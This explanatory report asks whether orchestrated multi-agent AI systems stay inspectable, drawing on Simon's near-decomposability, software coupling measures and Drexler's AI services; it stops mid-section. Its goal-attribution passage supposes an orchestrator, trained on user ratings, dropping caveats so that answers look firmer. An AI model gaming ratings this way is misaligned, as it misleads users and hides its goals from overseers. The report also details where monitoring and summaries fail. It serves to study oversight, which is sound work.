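# Whether AI systems built from narrow components stay inspectable as their coordination layer grows

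## What an orchestrated AI system is and what inspecting it means

An orchestrated AI system is a group of programs and AI models, called components, that each do one limited job under the direction of another program or model, called the orchestrator. The orchestrator splits a task, assigns the pieces to components and combines the results. The coordination layer is everything that determines how the components interact: the orchestrator, routing rules, shared memory and message formats. In most such systems today, the orchestrator and several components are large language models, which produce text and can call outside tools such as a search engine.

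Engineers build systems this way to reduce cost, increase speed and work around the limit on how much text one model can handle at once. The design also appeals to people who worry about controlling AI, because named parts that exchange logged messages look easier to oversee than one large model, whose workings lie in billions of numerical parameters. It is less clear whether this advantage lasts once the coordination layer does more of the work.

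The design is common but not universal. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined the code or public documentation of 70 projects for building agents, which are models that use tools in a loop until they finish a task. A single agent works alone in 30% of the projects. A central coordinator manages specialised workers in 18.6%, and most of the others delegate in some other way.

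### One request, step by step

A research assistant might have five parts: an orchestrator, a search tool, a summariser, a code runner and a checker. A user asks it whether rents in a certain city rose faster than wages between 2015 and 2025. The trace of the run records which part acted at each step, what input it received and what output it produced. The example trace below uses invented figures.

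| Step | Who acted | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | The user's question | A plan: find rents, find wages, compare their growth |
| 2 | Search tool | One query on rents, one on wages | A housing report and a table of wage statistics |
| 3 | Summariser | Both documents, with the instruction "figures only" | Monthly rent 800, then 1,200; monthly wage 2,000, then 2,600 |
| 4 | Code runner | The four figures and a growth formula | Rents up 50%, wages up 30% |
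| 5 | Orchestrator | The two growth rates | A draft answer |
| 6 | Checker | The draft and the summary | Pass: every figure matches |
| 7 | Orchestrator | The approved draft | "Yes, rents rose faster than wages" |

An orchestrated AI system can run on a simple loop. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a framework in which a program sends the conversation so far to a model, runs any tools the reply calls for and appends the results. It repeats this until a reply contains no tool calls or the loop reaches a set limit. The saved conversation also serves as a record. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) calls for a fuller record that includes the prompts, tool calls, responses, delays and errors at every step. It argues that once a model partly determines the order of events, with some randomness, reading the program is no longer enough to know what it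 will do.

Practice lags behind. Wei found no audit trail at all in 40% of the projects, plain text logs in 35%, structured records of actions, actors and times in 20%, and records that resist tampering in 5%. (These are trails of security events, and a project may well keep debugging logs without one, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many systems have a usable trace.)

### Three questions under one word

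Suppose the answer about rents is wrong. The housing report's figure for 2015 covered all tenancies, while its figure for 2025 covered only new lettings, which cost more. A footnote in the report noted the change, but the summariser left it out.

Can an overseer read what passes between the parts? Here, yes. Every message is in English or simple arithmetic.

The overseer has less success with failure attribution, which means finding the part at fault. The summariser dropped the footnote, but the orchestrator had given it the instruction "figures only". The checker compared the draft with the summary, and the orchestrator never gave it the report. A better summariser would probably have made the same error under the same instruction. A different instruction would have prevented the error, and a checker with access to the report might have too. The trace is fully legible, but the overseer could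 still reasonably attribute the failure to the summariser, the checker or the orchestrator.

Goal attribution means saying what the system is trying to bring about. Suppose the developer trained the orchestrator on user ratings, and users rate firm answers above hedged ones. Footnotes lead to hedges, so an orchestrator that asks for "figures only" would get better ratings. But an orchestrator tuned for accuracy that keeps messages short to save money could produce the same seven rows. An overseer could not tell the two apart from one trace. They would need many runs, or an experiment in which they change what the ratings reward, retrain the orchestrator, and see whether the instruction changes too.

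Conversely, an overseer may be able to locate a fault in a system whose messages nobody can read. If the components exchanged long lists of numbers instead of sentences, the overseer could still replace one component at a time with a copy known to work, rerun the request and see which replacement removes the error. A system is fully inspectable only if it passes on all three counts, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

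### How a coordination layer grows

Coordination layers differ in how much of the coordination is specified in human-written code. Four stages cover most of the range, though real products straddle them.

In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the order of steps. The research assistant would always search, summarise, compute and check, and models would only fill in the content of each step. An overseer can read the whole coordination layer before anything runs. The deep-research command in Claude Code, a coding assistant, is a close current example. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command runs a supplied script that searches from several angles, cross-checks the sources and writes a cited report. Copilot Fusion, which GitHub (2026) made generally available in October, also follows one of three set patterns: one model answers alone; a cheap model drafts and a judge either accepts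 the draft or passes the task to a stronger model; or one model drafts, a second criticises and the first revises. But the software, not the user, chooses the models and the pattern for each prompt, though administrators can restrict which models it may choose from.

With a prompted orchestrator, the programmer writes guidance in ordinary language, and a model rather than code determines the order of steps, the division of labour and when to stop. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a deployed system similar to the rent example. A lead agent plans, sends out search agents (subagents) in parallel, reads their findings, decides whether to search again, and then passes everything to an agent that attaches citations. The prompt includes guidance on effort, with one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each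 for a comparison. Anyone can read those numbers, but a model may follow them only loosely, whereas a programmed limit of ten calls would prevent an eleventh.

The lead agent writes a custom task for each searcher, which is a step towards the third stage, where the orchestrator creates components during the run. Claude Code's dynamic workflows fully reach that stage. The model writes a program for the task, and the program launches tens to hundreds of parallel subagents, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. Because the components are created during the run, there is no list of them beforehand.

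This stage can be easier to read than the one before it. Anthropic's documentation frames the choice as one of "who holds the plan". When the model coordinates turn by turn, the plan is in its working text. A workflow script holds the loops, branches and intermediate results, and a user can open it, compare it with the script of an earlier run, edit it and relaunch it. A progress view lists each agent's prompt, recent tool calls and result. The model, rather than a person, designs the division of labour, and it designs a new one for the next task. An approval prompt lets the user read the script before it runs, but runs launched in the tool's non-interactive mode never show that prompt.

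Roles can also change during a run. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Chen, 2026) presents a system whose subagents can ask the orchestrator to change their set-up as they work, whereas earlier methods fixed a subagent's goal and tools when it was created. Task success rose by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest alternative on three benchmarks, so giving up fixed roles has a practical benefit. But it also makes oversight harder, because a component's initial job description may not match what it is doing by the end of the run.

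In the fourth stage, Chen's system uses those requests and the final result to train the orchestrator. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, a commercial example, is a language model trained to call other language models. Customers use it through one interface, as if it were a single model. Sakana AI contrasts this approach with prescribing teams, roles or workflows, and describes the collaboration patterns that Fugu learns as "non-obvious but highly efficient". Kimi's Agent Swarm, where training changes only the orchestrator, also belongs to this stage. Here even the plain-language guidance is no longer the main source of the coordination. An overseer with access to the logs can see which model received which subtask, but the rule behind the choice is in the orchestrator's parameters.

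### What the parts make easier, and what they leave

Building a system from parts has real advantages. Small components are easier to test, because a developer can try the code runner on a thousand sums without running the rest of the system. An overseer can check a component's behaviour against its named role, and a summariser that tries to send e-mail is plainly outside its role. Developers can also place restrictions at the boundaries between parts. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) recommends barring agents that read untrusted public content from high-privilege actions and leaving those actions to other agents. It also credits separate agents with countering "goal drift", the gradual loss of the original objective as a model repeatedly summarises a long session and drops details, since a subagent with a short, narrow job has fewer details to lose.

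Logged messages also help engineers diagnose failures. Users of Anthropic's research system complained that its agents were missing obvious information, and the engineers could not tell whether bad queries, poor sources or broken tools were the cause. Anthropic reports that full tracing let them find the causes and fix the problems systematically. One large model that did all the work internally would have had no messages between components to inspect.

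The doubt is that the difficulty of inspection has moved from the components to the coordination layer. In the rent example, no component broke. The failure came from an instruction and from what the checker did and did not receive, both of which belong to the coordination layer. Anthropic describes similar problems in a real system. Early versions of its lead agent created 50 subagents for simple queries. After a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Small changes to the lead agent altered the subagents' behaviour in ways the engineers could not predict, and they concluded that success depends on understanding the interactions as well as the individual agents. This is a developer's recollection and doesn't say how often the problems occurred, but developers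 have little reason to exaggerate them.

*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model inside a working AI product in the past year while keeping the rest of the application. In principle, such a swap can mean changing one line of code, but only 13% of those whose companies had made one said it was close to that easy. 70% said it took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Labour is an indirect sign of how hard a system is to inspect, but if the parts were as separate as their interfaces suggest, most swaps should be easy. Coupling, the degree to which one part's behaviour depends on the state of another, therefore seems to be stronger than the diagrams imply, which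 would make these systems further from what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable.

### From explaining models to explaining systems

Research on interpretability, the effort to make AI decisions understandable to people, developed around single models. A typical method scores how much each feature of the input contributed to one prediction. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods do not carry over to systems of interacting parts. Its clearest example is SHAP, a widely used scoring method that credits a feature with the average difference it makes when it joins each possible subset of the others. Applied to the five parts of the research assistant, SHAP involves 32 subsets, most of them meaningless because, for example, the summariser has nothing to summarise without the search tool. If the assistant works only when all five parts are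 present, only the last part to join makes a difference. Each part is last equally often, so each receives exactly one fifth of the credit, which is calculated correctly but does not help find a fault.

Zhu and colleagues argue that better methods for explaining each component would not be enough to explain the whole system, because explanations of different parts take incompatible forms. A map of the important pixels in an image, for example, cannot be combined with a log of tool calls. Errors can also spread between steps. A mistake at one step may narrow the reasoning two steps later, then bias the choice of tool, and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step. When many users' requests overlap, it becomes difficult even to tell which explanations belong to the failed request. Current tools also do not show which memories an agent stored, retrieved or ignored, or which message another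 agent misunderstood, according to Zhu and colleagues. They base their argument on the design of these systems and did not test it.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, first tested feature scores on a traditional task, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. The scores were fairly stable. With a simple classifier, the rankings before and after small changes to the text correlated at 0.86. The researchers then tested agents that use tools, including one that handled 50 airline customer-service tasks. A separate language model read each trace, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked violations of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools or keeping a consistent picture of the bookings. It found an inconsistent picture in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. By applying SHAP to these marks, the researchers could rank the rules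 by importance across all runs, but they could identify what had gone wrong in a particular run only from the traces.

That supports inspecting whole runs rather than single predictions, with some reservations. The main contrast is based on 16 flagged runs, and the percentages imply 19 failures, while the paper's results table lists 22. More importantly for finding faults, incorrect tool calls were more common in successful airline runs than in failed ones, so a visible error need not be what caused a failure. Chaduvula and colleagues also warn that the reasoning a model writes into a trace is a self-report and may not match what drove its actions, so they want each stated intention compared with the action that followed.

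In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build that comparison into a game between language models. For each decision, they collect the model's stated reasoning and its current beliefs about its opponents, and check both against reference signals from the game. They conclude that explainability depends on the interaction. If the same is true of the research assistant, an explanation of the summariser that is sound under one orchestrator may not hold under another.

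## Simon's nearly decomposable systems and how software engineers measure coupling

An overseer can study one component on its own only if the rest of the system has little effect on it. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) worked out how small that effect must be. Simon, an economist who also took part in the earliest AI research, wanted to explain why people can understand complex systems at all. He defined a complex system, roughly, as a large number of parts that "interact in a nonsimple way", so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily infer what the whole will do. He argued that people can understand such systems because most of the ones they meet are hierarchies, with subsystems inside larger subsystems, and links within a subsystem are usually much stronger than links between subsystems.

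### Watches and safes

Simon introduced the advantages of hierarchy with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each, and customers often phone while they are working. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

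Simon assumed a 1% chance of a phone call each time either watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which by Simon's figures happens 44 times in a million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Hora needs only ten additions without a call and manages this 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but he has to complete 111 units per watch: 100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself. An interruption destroys an average of 100 parts of work for Tempus and about five for Hora. Simon multiplied the three ratios (1/111 for the units, 100/5 for the lost work and about 20,000 for the attempts) and concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. The method is rough. Counting every part added, including the wasted ones, gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,200 for Hora, a ratio nearer 2,000, which is still more than large enough to support Simon's argument.

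Simon used the parable to explain that hierarchies are common because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. The parable is also relevant to oversight because an interruption damages only one of Hora's units. In *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability*, Egidi and Marengo generalise this to any system with Hora's structure, in which damage is more likely to stay in the part where it began. If so, an overseer who sees the damage knows roughly where to look.

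Another of Simon's examples is closer to fault-finding. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who can test only the complete combination should expect to try about 50 billion billion of them. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, and the expected number of trials falls to 500. An overseer who can check each component separately has a similar advantage over one who can see only whether the final answer is right. Logs and named parts are useful largely because they should make such checks possible. In the rent example, these checks would have found nothing, since no component had broken.

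### One thermometer per room

Simon's main example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. At first, temperatures differ widely between cubicles and between rooms. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

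The rates of heat flow form a matrix, a table with one row and one column per cubicle. Each entry gives the flow between two cubicles per degree of difference in their temperatures. The entry is zero if the two have no common wall, large if only a partition separates them, and small if a room wall does. Here is a matrix with invented figures for four cubicles in a row, the first two in room A and the others in room B:

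| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0.02 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 0.02 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

When the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries fall inside square blocks along the diagonal. Every entry outside the blocks is at most a small number that Simon called epsilon (ε), here 0.02. He called such a matrix nearly decomposable. If epsilon were zero, the rooms would be separate systems.

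Simon drew two propositions from this structure. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each depends on the others "in only an aggregate way". Room A's overall temperature eventually affects room B, but the history of any one cubicle in room A makes no noticeable difference. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the entire building will behave.

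This can be read as a condition for overseeing a system with fewer readings. An overseer can take one reading per group instead of many if the links within groups are much stronger than those between them, each group has had time to settle, and the rest of the system responds only to the group's overall state. In a multi-agent research system, a subagent's report is equivalent to the thermometer reading, and the overseer reads it instead of the 15 tool calls behind it. That is safe as long as nothing elsewhere depends on a detail the report omits. In the rent example, something elsewhere did depend on the footnote that the summariser dropped.

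The groups need not match the labels on a diagram. Simon proposed identifying social groups by who interacts with whom, not who lives near whom, and remarked that in human organisations the formal hierarchy "exists only on paper". He also noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific links over long distances, which makes physical closeness a poorer guide to structure. Software has no physical distances, so a chart of five components in five boxes is a hypothesis about where the strong links are. A trace of the messages between components is better evidence.

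### The theorem and its margin of error

The two propositions rest on a proof published a year earlier in Ando and Simon's *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). The paper showed that a nearly decomposable system behaves in the short run like a set of independent subsystems, and in the long run like an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem.

Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, stated the result for systems that move at random between a fixed set of states. Let x(t) be the list of probabilities of being in each state at time t, and let the matrix Q hold the probabilities of moving from one state to another, so that x(t+1) = x(t)Q. The matrix can be written as Q = Q\* + εC. Q\* has blocks along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so under Q\* alone the groups of states would never interact.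 The term εC adds the weak links. No entry of C exceeds 1 in absolute value, and each row sums to zero, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

The theorem has two parts. First, for any standard of accuracy, there is some epsilon above zero at which the real system's short-run behaviour matches that of the fully separated one to that standard. Second, even in the long run, when the weak links may have changed a group's total by a large amount, the variables inside the group stay in nearly the same ratio to one another as they would without those links.

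*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same process for two groups by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by itself, which gives the probabilities after two steps, three steps and so on. After a fairly short time, the rows within each diagonal block become almost identical, which means that where the system started within its group no longer matters. Which group it started in still matters at that point, and this effect fades only later.

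*Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* (Iwasaki and Bhandari, 1988) uses a numerical example to show why the constant ratios are useful. It models four species in two pairs, with coefficients of up to 50 within a pair and no more than 0.003 between pairs. After the initial adjustment, the first pair's population always divides 32% to 68%, and the second pair's 28% to 72%, so someone who knows only the two totals can recover all four populations. A thermometer works for the same reason, though in a room of equal cubicles the ratio is one to one.

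Besides weak links between groups, Iwasaki and Bhandari also require every group's slow adjustment to be slower than all the fast adjustments inside any group, a condition they trace to Courtois. In their example, the slow rates are 0.57 and 2.6 and the fast ones are 47 and 50, so even the closest slow and fast rates differ by a factor of 18. If one group took days to settle internally while others exchanged heat within hours, one reading per group would never be enough to describe the whole system.

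According to Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest coupling between groups, how sensitive each group's equilibrium is to small disturbances, and how firmly each group holds together. Truffet (1997), in *Near Complete Decomposability*, gives the error as at most proportional to epsilon, the coupling between groups, so halving the coupling should roughly halve the worst error. No published work appears to estimate epsilon for a system of language models. Even without an estimate, the result implies that an overseer who reads summaries accepts an error whose size depends on the strongest link between groups, not the average one.

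Courtois applied the theorem to computers that run several programs at once and move data between fast and slow memory, and showed that they are nearly decomposable because of how their memory works. The aggregate description then let him find a fault that belonged to no single part. The processor's efficiency varied with the number of programs in memory, and this could make the entire machine unstable. Response times grew less than proportionally to the load up to a critical point, and more than proportionally beyond it. So a description with few variables can reveal failures of the whole system, provided the system's structure justifies using one.

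### What a strong hub does

Components in an orchestrated system seldom communicate directly. Most of their traffic passes through the orchestrator, which is linked to every component, whereas each room in a building touches only its neighbours. The following example applies Simon's heat equations to a system invented for this report.

Four components form two pairs. The coupling inside each pair is 1, the pairs have no direct link, and a hub exchanges heat with all four components at strength c. Call the states of the first pair a₁ and a₂ and the state of the hub h. Then:

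- da₁/dt = (a₂ − a₁) + c(h − a₁)
- da₂/dt = (a₁ − a₂) + c(h − a₂)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes h and leaves d(a₁ − a₂)/dt = −(2 + c)(a₁ − a₂), so a difference within a pair decays at rate 2 + c. Averaging the two lines removes the flows inside the pair, so the average A of the first pair follows dA/dt = c(h − A). The average B of the second pair follows the same equation, so d(A − B)/dt = −c(A − B), and a difference between the pairs decays at rate c. The ratio of the two rates is (2 + c)/c, or 1 + 2/c.

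| Strength of hub, c | Decay rate within a pair | Decay rate between pairs | Ratio | Difference between pairs that remains when the difference within a pair has fallen to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 101 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 11 | 66% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10% |

With a weak hub, the members of each pair agree long before the two pairs agree with each other. During that period, an overseer can learn nearly everything from one reading per pair. A strong hub almost eliminates this period, because by the time the members of a pair agree, the two pairs nearly agree as well. Before that point, the overseer needs a reading from every component. The links inside the pairs are as strong as before, so this change comes entirely from the stronger hub, which removes the gap between fast agreement within pairs and slow agreement between them.

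In a building this would do little harm, since the whole building would soon reach one temperature, which a single thermometer could measure. AI components do not settle on a common value, because each new message disturbs them again. An overseer of a strongly coupled system may therefore never get past the early phase in which every reading matters. The calculation shows only the direction of the effect, because heat flows both ways at the same rate and only evens out differences, whereas an orchestrator chooses what to pass on and can put anything into a message.

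The equations also show that the pairs influence each other only because the hub responds to one and then acts on the other. If h followed a timetable fixed in advance, the two pairs would still drift towards the same state, because both follow the hub, but nothing that happened in one pair could affect the other, however large c was. The difference between a hub on a timetable and one that responds is roughly the difference between an orchestrator that sends out a fixed set of instructions and one that reads the first results before writing the next task.

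Simon discussed a similar case. He argued that economies are nearly decomposable, because the price of a commodity depends mostly on the prices of a few others and on broad averages, but he made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other sectors. He modified the notion of decomposability "slightly" and gave consumption a special role in the analysis. An overseer could treat an orchestrator similarly, by reading everything that passes through it and only summaries of the rest. With that full record, the overseer could again study each pair in the example separately, since its members respond only to each other and to a known input. This puts all the difficult reading in one place, which may be acceptable when the orchestrator is a short script, but much less so when it is a trained model.

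### Counting the parts that a change can reach

Simon's test requires knowing the strength of every link, which engineers rarely do for a large program. They often use a coarser tool, the design structure matrix, or dependency matrix. It has a row and a column for each part of the program, and a mark wherever the part in the row depends on the part in the column. These marks show only direct dependencies, so engineers then add marks for indirect ones. If the first part depends on the second and the second on the third, a change to the third can reach the first, so the first part's row also gets a mark in the third part's column. Once all the indirect dependencies are marked, the share of marked cells is the propagation cost, which is the fraction of the system that a change to an average part can reach, directly or indirectly.

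A hub with four tools has five parts, so its dependency matrix has 25 cells. Each part counts as depending on itself, which fills five cells. If the hub depends on the tools but the tools do not depend on the hub, four more cells are filled and the propagation cost is 9 of 25, or 36%. A change to one tool can then affect the hub but not the other tools. If the tools also depend on what the hub writes, this adds only four direct dependencies, but each tool now depends indirectly on every other tool through the hub, and the propagation cost rises to 25 of 25, or 100%.

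As the number of tools grows, the propagation cost falls if dependence is one-way, reaching about 2% with 100 tools, but stays at 100% if dependence is two-way. One-way dependence is normal in conventional software. A square-root function, for example, works the same way whatever calls it, and its author can test it against a written specification. A subagent built on a language model behaves differently depending on how the orchestrator words its task, so most multi-agent systems have two-way dependence. By this measure, adding more specialised components to them does not limit how far a change spreads.

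Coupling varies a good deal between real programs. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, used dependency matrices to compare the Linux operating system, which volunteers and companies had developed in the open, with the Mozilla web browser, which had begun as a company's proprietary product. The first version of Mozilla was significantly less modular than Linux. Its developers then redesigned it to make it more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular than both the old one and Linux. MacCormack and colleagues call their results exploratory, and two products are too few to show that open development leads to looser coupling. The redesign is better evidence that a team can deliberately reduce coupling, even in a large existing program, because the comparison is between two versions of the same program.

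*How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?*, a later study of the browser that grew out of Mozilla, reports that a change to a randomly chosen file can affect, on average, ten other files directly and over 2,300 indirectly. Over the period studied, the complexity inside files and the number of direct dependencies fell, but the propagation cost, a measure of how far changes can spread, held steady. Someone who inspected only the individual files would have seen the improvement and missed that a change could still spread as far as before.

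Propagation cost is a crude measure because each cell in the matrix holds only a yes or a no. Egidi and Marengo separate three things that Simon could have meant by more intense interaction inside a group: the parts affect each other more strongly, the effects arrive sooner, or more of the possible links exist. Propagation cost captures only the last. The three hubs in the table above, with strengths of 0.02, 0.2 and 2, would all score 100%, although one of them leaves the pairs easy to read separately and another does not. The measure also treats a change that could reach a part the same as one that usually does, and most edits to a Firefox file presumably disturb far fewer than 2,300 other files. If the matrix is complete, a low score is good evidence that faults will stay local. A high score is only a warning until someone measures how strong the links are.

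### Dependencies that no matrix lists

Listing every dependency is harder once parts of a program learn from data. In conventional code, a compiler can list which file uses which. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, all engineers at Google, pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that few comparable tools existed for dependencies that run through data. They summed up their experience as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model uses many inputs and the typical values of one shift, training will alter the weight that the model gives to all the others. The same happens when engineers add an input, remove one, or change a setting in the training process.

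Some of Sculley and colleagues' examples concern links between models. One model's predictions may go into a log, and another team may start using that log without telling anyone. The first model now has what they call an undeclared consumer, and any change to it can break a system that the model's owners don't know about. Two systems may also affect each other through the outside world. If one program picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, improving the first changes what users click on, and therefore the data the second learns from. A dependency matrix drawn from the code would not show either of these dependencies.

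Improving one component can make the whole system worse. Suppose one model's scores are consistently too high, and a second model has learned to allow for that. If someone corrects the first model, the second goes on subtracting the old error, and the final output gets worse. Sculley and colleagues describe chains of such corrections that end in deadlock, where an improvement to any single component harms the system. One of their remedies is to keep using a frozen version of the first model's output until engineers have fully checked the new one, though the frozen version can become out of date and someone has to maintain it.

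Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and reported no measurements, and "everything" is an exaggeration, since the Firefox figures show that even indirect reach has limits. They were also writing about models that make predictions, years before language models directed one another. But the mechanism applies there too. A developer who rewords an orchestrator's prompt until it works well with a particular summariser has fitted the prompt to that summariser's behaviour, including its faults. If the developer then switches to a better summariser, the prompt may no longer suit it. This would explain some of the weeks of extra work that companies reported after swapping a single model, although the survey did not cover causes.

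### Whether good groups exist, and who can find them

All of this assumes that the system has groups to find. Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny minority of conceivable systems, but based his case on how common they are in nature. *Simon on complexity*, an essay about the 1996 edition of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, questions whether they are as common in society. In a nonlinear system, where effects need not be proportional to their causes, a small initial difference can produce a large one later, making it hard to separate one subsystem's influence from another's. The essay speculates that a broken phone chain or one leader's defection might have decided whether a city rose up in the Arab Spring of 2011, but it does not show that social systems are mathematically chaotic.

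The objection has some force for AI systems. Language models are highly nonlinear, which fits the unpredictable effects of small changes to Anthropic's lead agent. But nonlinearity alone doesn't rule out near-decomposability. Mathematicians have extended the result to nonlinear modules whose behavior quickly stops depending on their starting conditions, provided that the whole system changes slowly enough compared with the modules. A subagent comes close to meeting the first requirement if it starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, but not if it carries notes from task to task or reads from a memory shared with other subagents.

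Simon also wrote that if important systems exist that are complex without being hierarchic, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding". Hierarchies might then seem common because they are the systems that people manage to study. He left open whether this was the reason or whether hierarchies really are more common, though he thought the second was at least half of the explanation, since his watchmaker argument shows that hierarchies form faster. That argument is weaker for orchestrated AI, because it applies to systems that grow by combining stable parts, while an orchestrator starts with a whole task and divides it. Egidi and Marengo, who discuss the same contrast in economies, point out that anyone who divides a problem too complex to solve whole has to guess where the divisions are. Treating the pieces as independent almost inevitably ignores some real connections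 between them and causes systematic mistakes.

A system can therefore be nearly decomposable and hide the fact that its task is not. If an orchestrator lets subagents return only short reports, they have to interact in aggregate, and the system will look well separated on any measure of its traffic. But if the task has strong links between parts given to different subagents, as when the meaning of a rent figure in one part depends on a footnote in another, the system will make errors there, and the trace will contain no message about the missing connection.

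Finding the right way to divide a system into groups is hard even with complete information. *Aggregability is NP-Hard* (Kreinovich and Shpak, 2006) studies systems in which one combined variable per group is enough to predict how all the combined variables will change. For example, a population with ten genes in two versions each has 1,024 possible genotypes, but if every mutation has the same effect, 11 combined variables are enough, one for each possible number of mutations. The paper proves that deciding whether such a grouping exists is NP-hard, even for linear systems and only two groups. This means that no method can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. In the worst case, an analyst may have to try every division. There are 15 ways to divide five components into two groups, and about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 subagents.

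The proof concerns exact groupings and worst cases, so an approximate method may still do well on ordinary systems. Kreinovich and Shpak also show that once someone supplies the groups of a linear system, finding the right combined variables is easy. Designers of orchestrated systems supply groups when they define named components with separate jobs, and an overseer can begin by testing whether those groups are the right ones. This helps less when the orchestrator creates new components for each task, because the overseer must repeat the test on every run. The difficulty also disappears if groups may overlap, but then a single reading can mix contributions from every component, which makes it of little use for tracing a fault.

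## Drexler's AI services and the dispute over whether coordination creates an agent

Simon's theory helps an overseer decide which parts of a system they can study separately, but it leaves open whether the parts together pursue a goal that none of them has alone. That question is central to a dispute over a proposal by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology.

In a common picture of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a single agent makes and carries out plans to reach its own goals, and its designers may get only one chance to set those goals correctly. In response, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described an alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, in which a growing collection of limited services could together do anything such an agent could. Developers could still build agents, but as one product among many.

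### A service for every task

In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah (2019) defines a service as an AI system that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. A translation service might draw on history, chemistry and psychology, but it takes in one text, produces another and stops.

The collection is comprehensive because one of the services is the development of new services. If no existing service covers a task, a development service trains a new model or combines existing ones. Drexler expected this to speed up AI research, because that research consists of human tasks and AI will take over more and more of those. The improvement happens in a development process that people can divide up and inspect, and no system has to rewrite itself.

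Drexler pictured services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a service nobody has built yet. A second layer behind the first consists of development services, which cover more tasks but are slower and more expensive to use. A system could match tasks with services by representing both as long lists of numbers, with each task close to the services that suit it. Software could already find the 100 nearest matches among more than 10 million such lists within milliseconds. General intelligence would then be a property of the whole set of services rather than of any single one.

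Drexler treated coordination as one more service. A company that runs a chemical plant needs chemists, engineers and accountants, but their coordinator needs only a small part of what each knows. In Simon's terms, Drexler assumed that most large tasks are nearly decomposable. He argued that putting all the work inside one opaque model would hide the division of labour without removing it.

Drexler found support in a translation model that contained thousands of small networks, all with the same design. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and during training they came to specialise in different aspects of the text, although nobody had assigned the specialities. This is good evidence that division of labour is efficient, but poor evidence that people will be able to understand the division, because training produced both the specialities and the rule for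 choosing between them.

Drexler accepted that individual services might remain opaque. He wanted developers to control them from outside by restricting what information they receive and retain, and how much computing power they use. Shah adds that if services communicate only through clearly defined channels, an overseer can infer from a service's inputs what information it could have, and can watch which other services it calls.

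### Why a collection of services need not share one goal

Many writers had assumed that a group of very capable agents would act as a single agent. The usual standard for a rational agent comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function u that gives each outcome o a number, such that the agent always chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of p(o | a) × u(o) over all outcomes, where p(o | a) is the probability of o given a.

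Drexler pointed out that this says little even about one service. A system that never acts meets the conditions, and so does one that acts only once, because neither can contradict itself. He also noted that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents into one. In this invented example, three services rank three compounds that might become drugs:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
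|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Cost | C | A | B |

Each service has a consistent ranking. But if they vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A utility function matching these results would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. So this system doesn't maximise any utility function over the compounds, although each of its services could.

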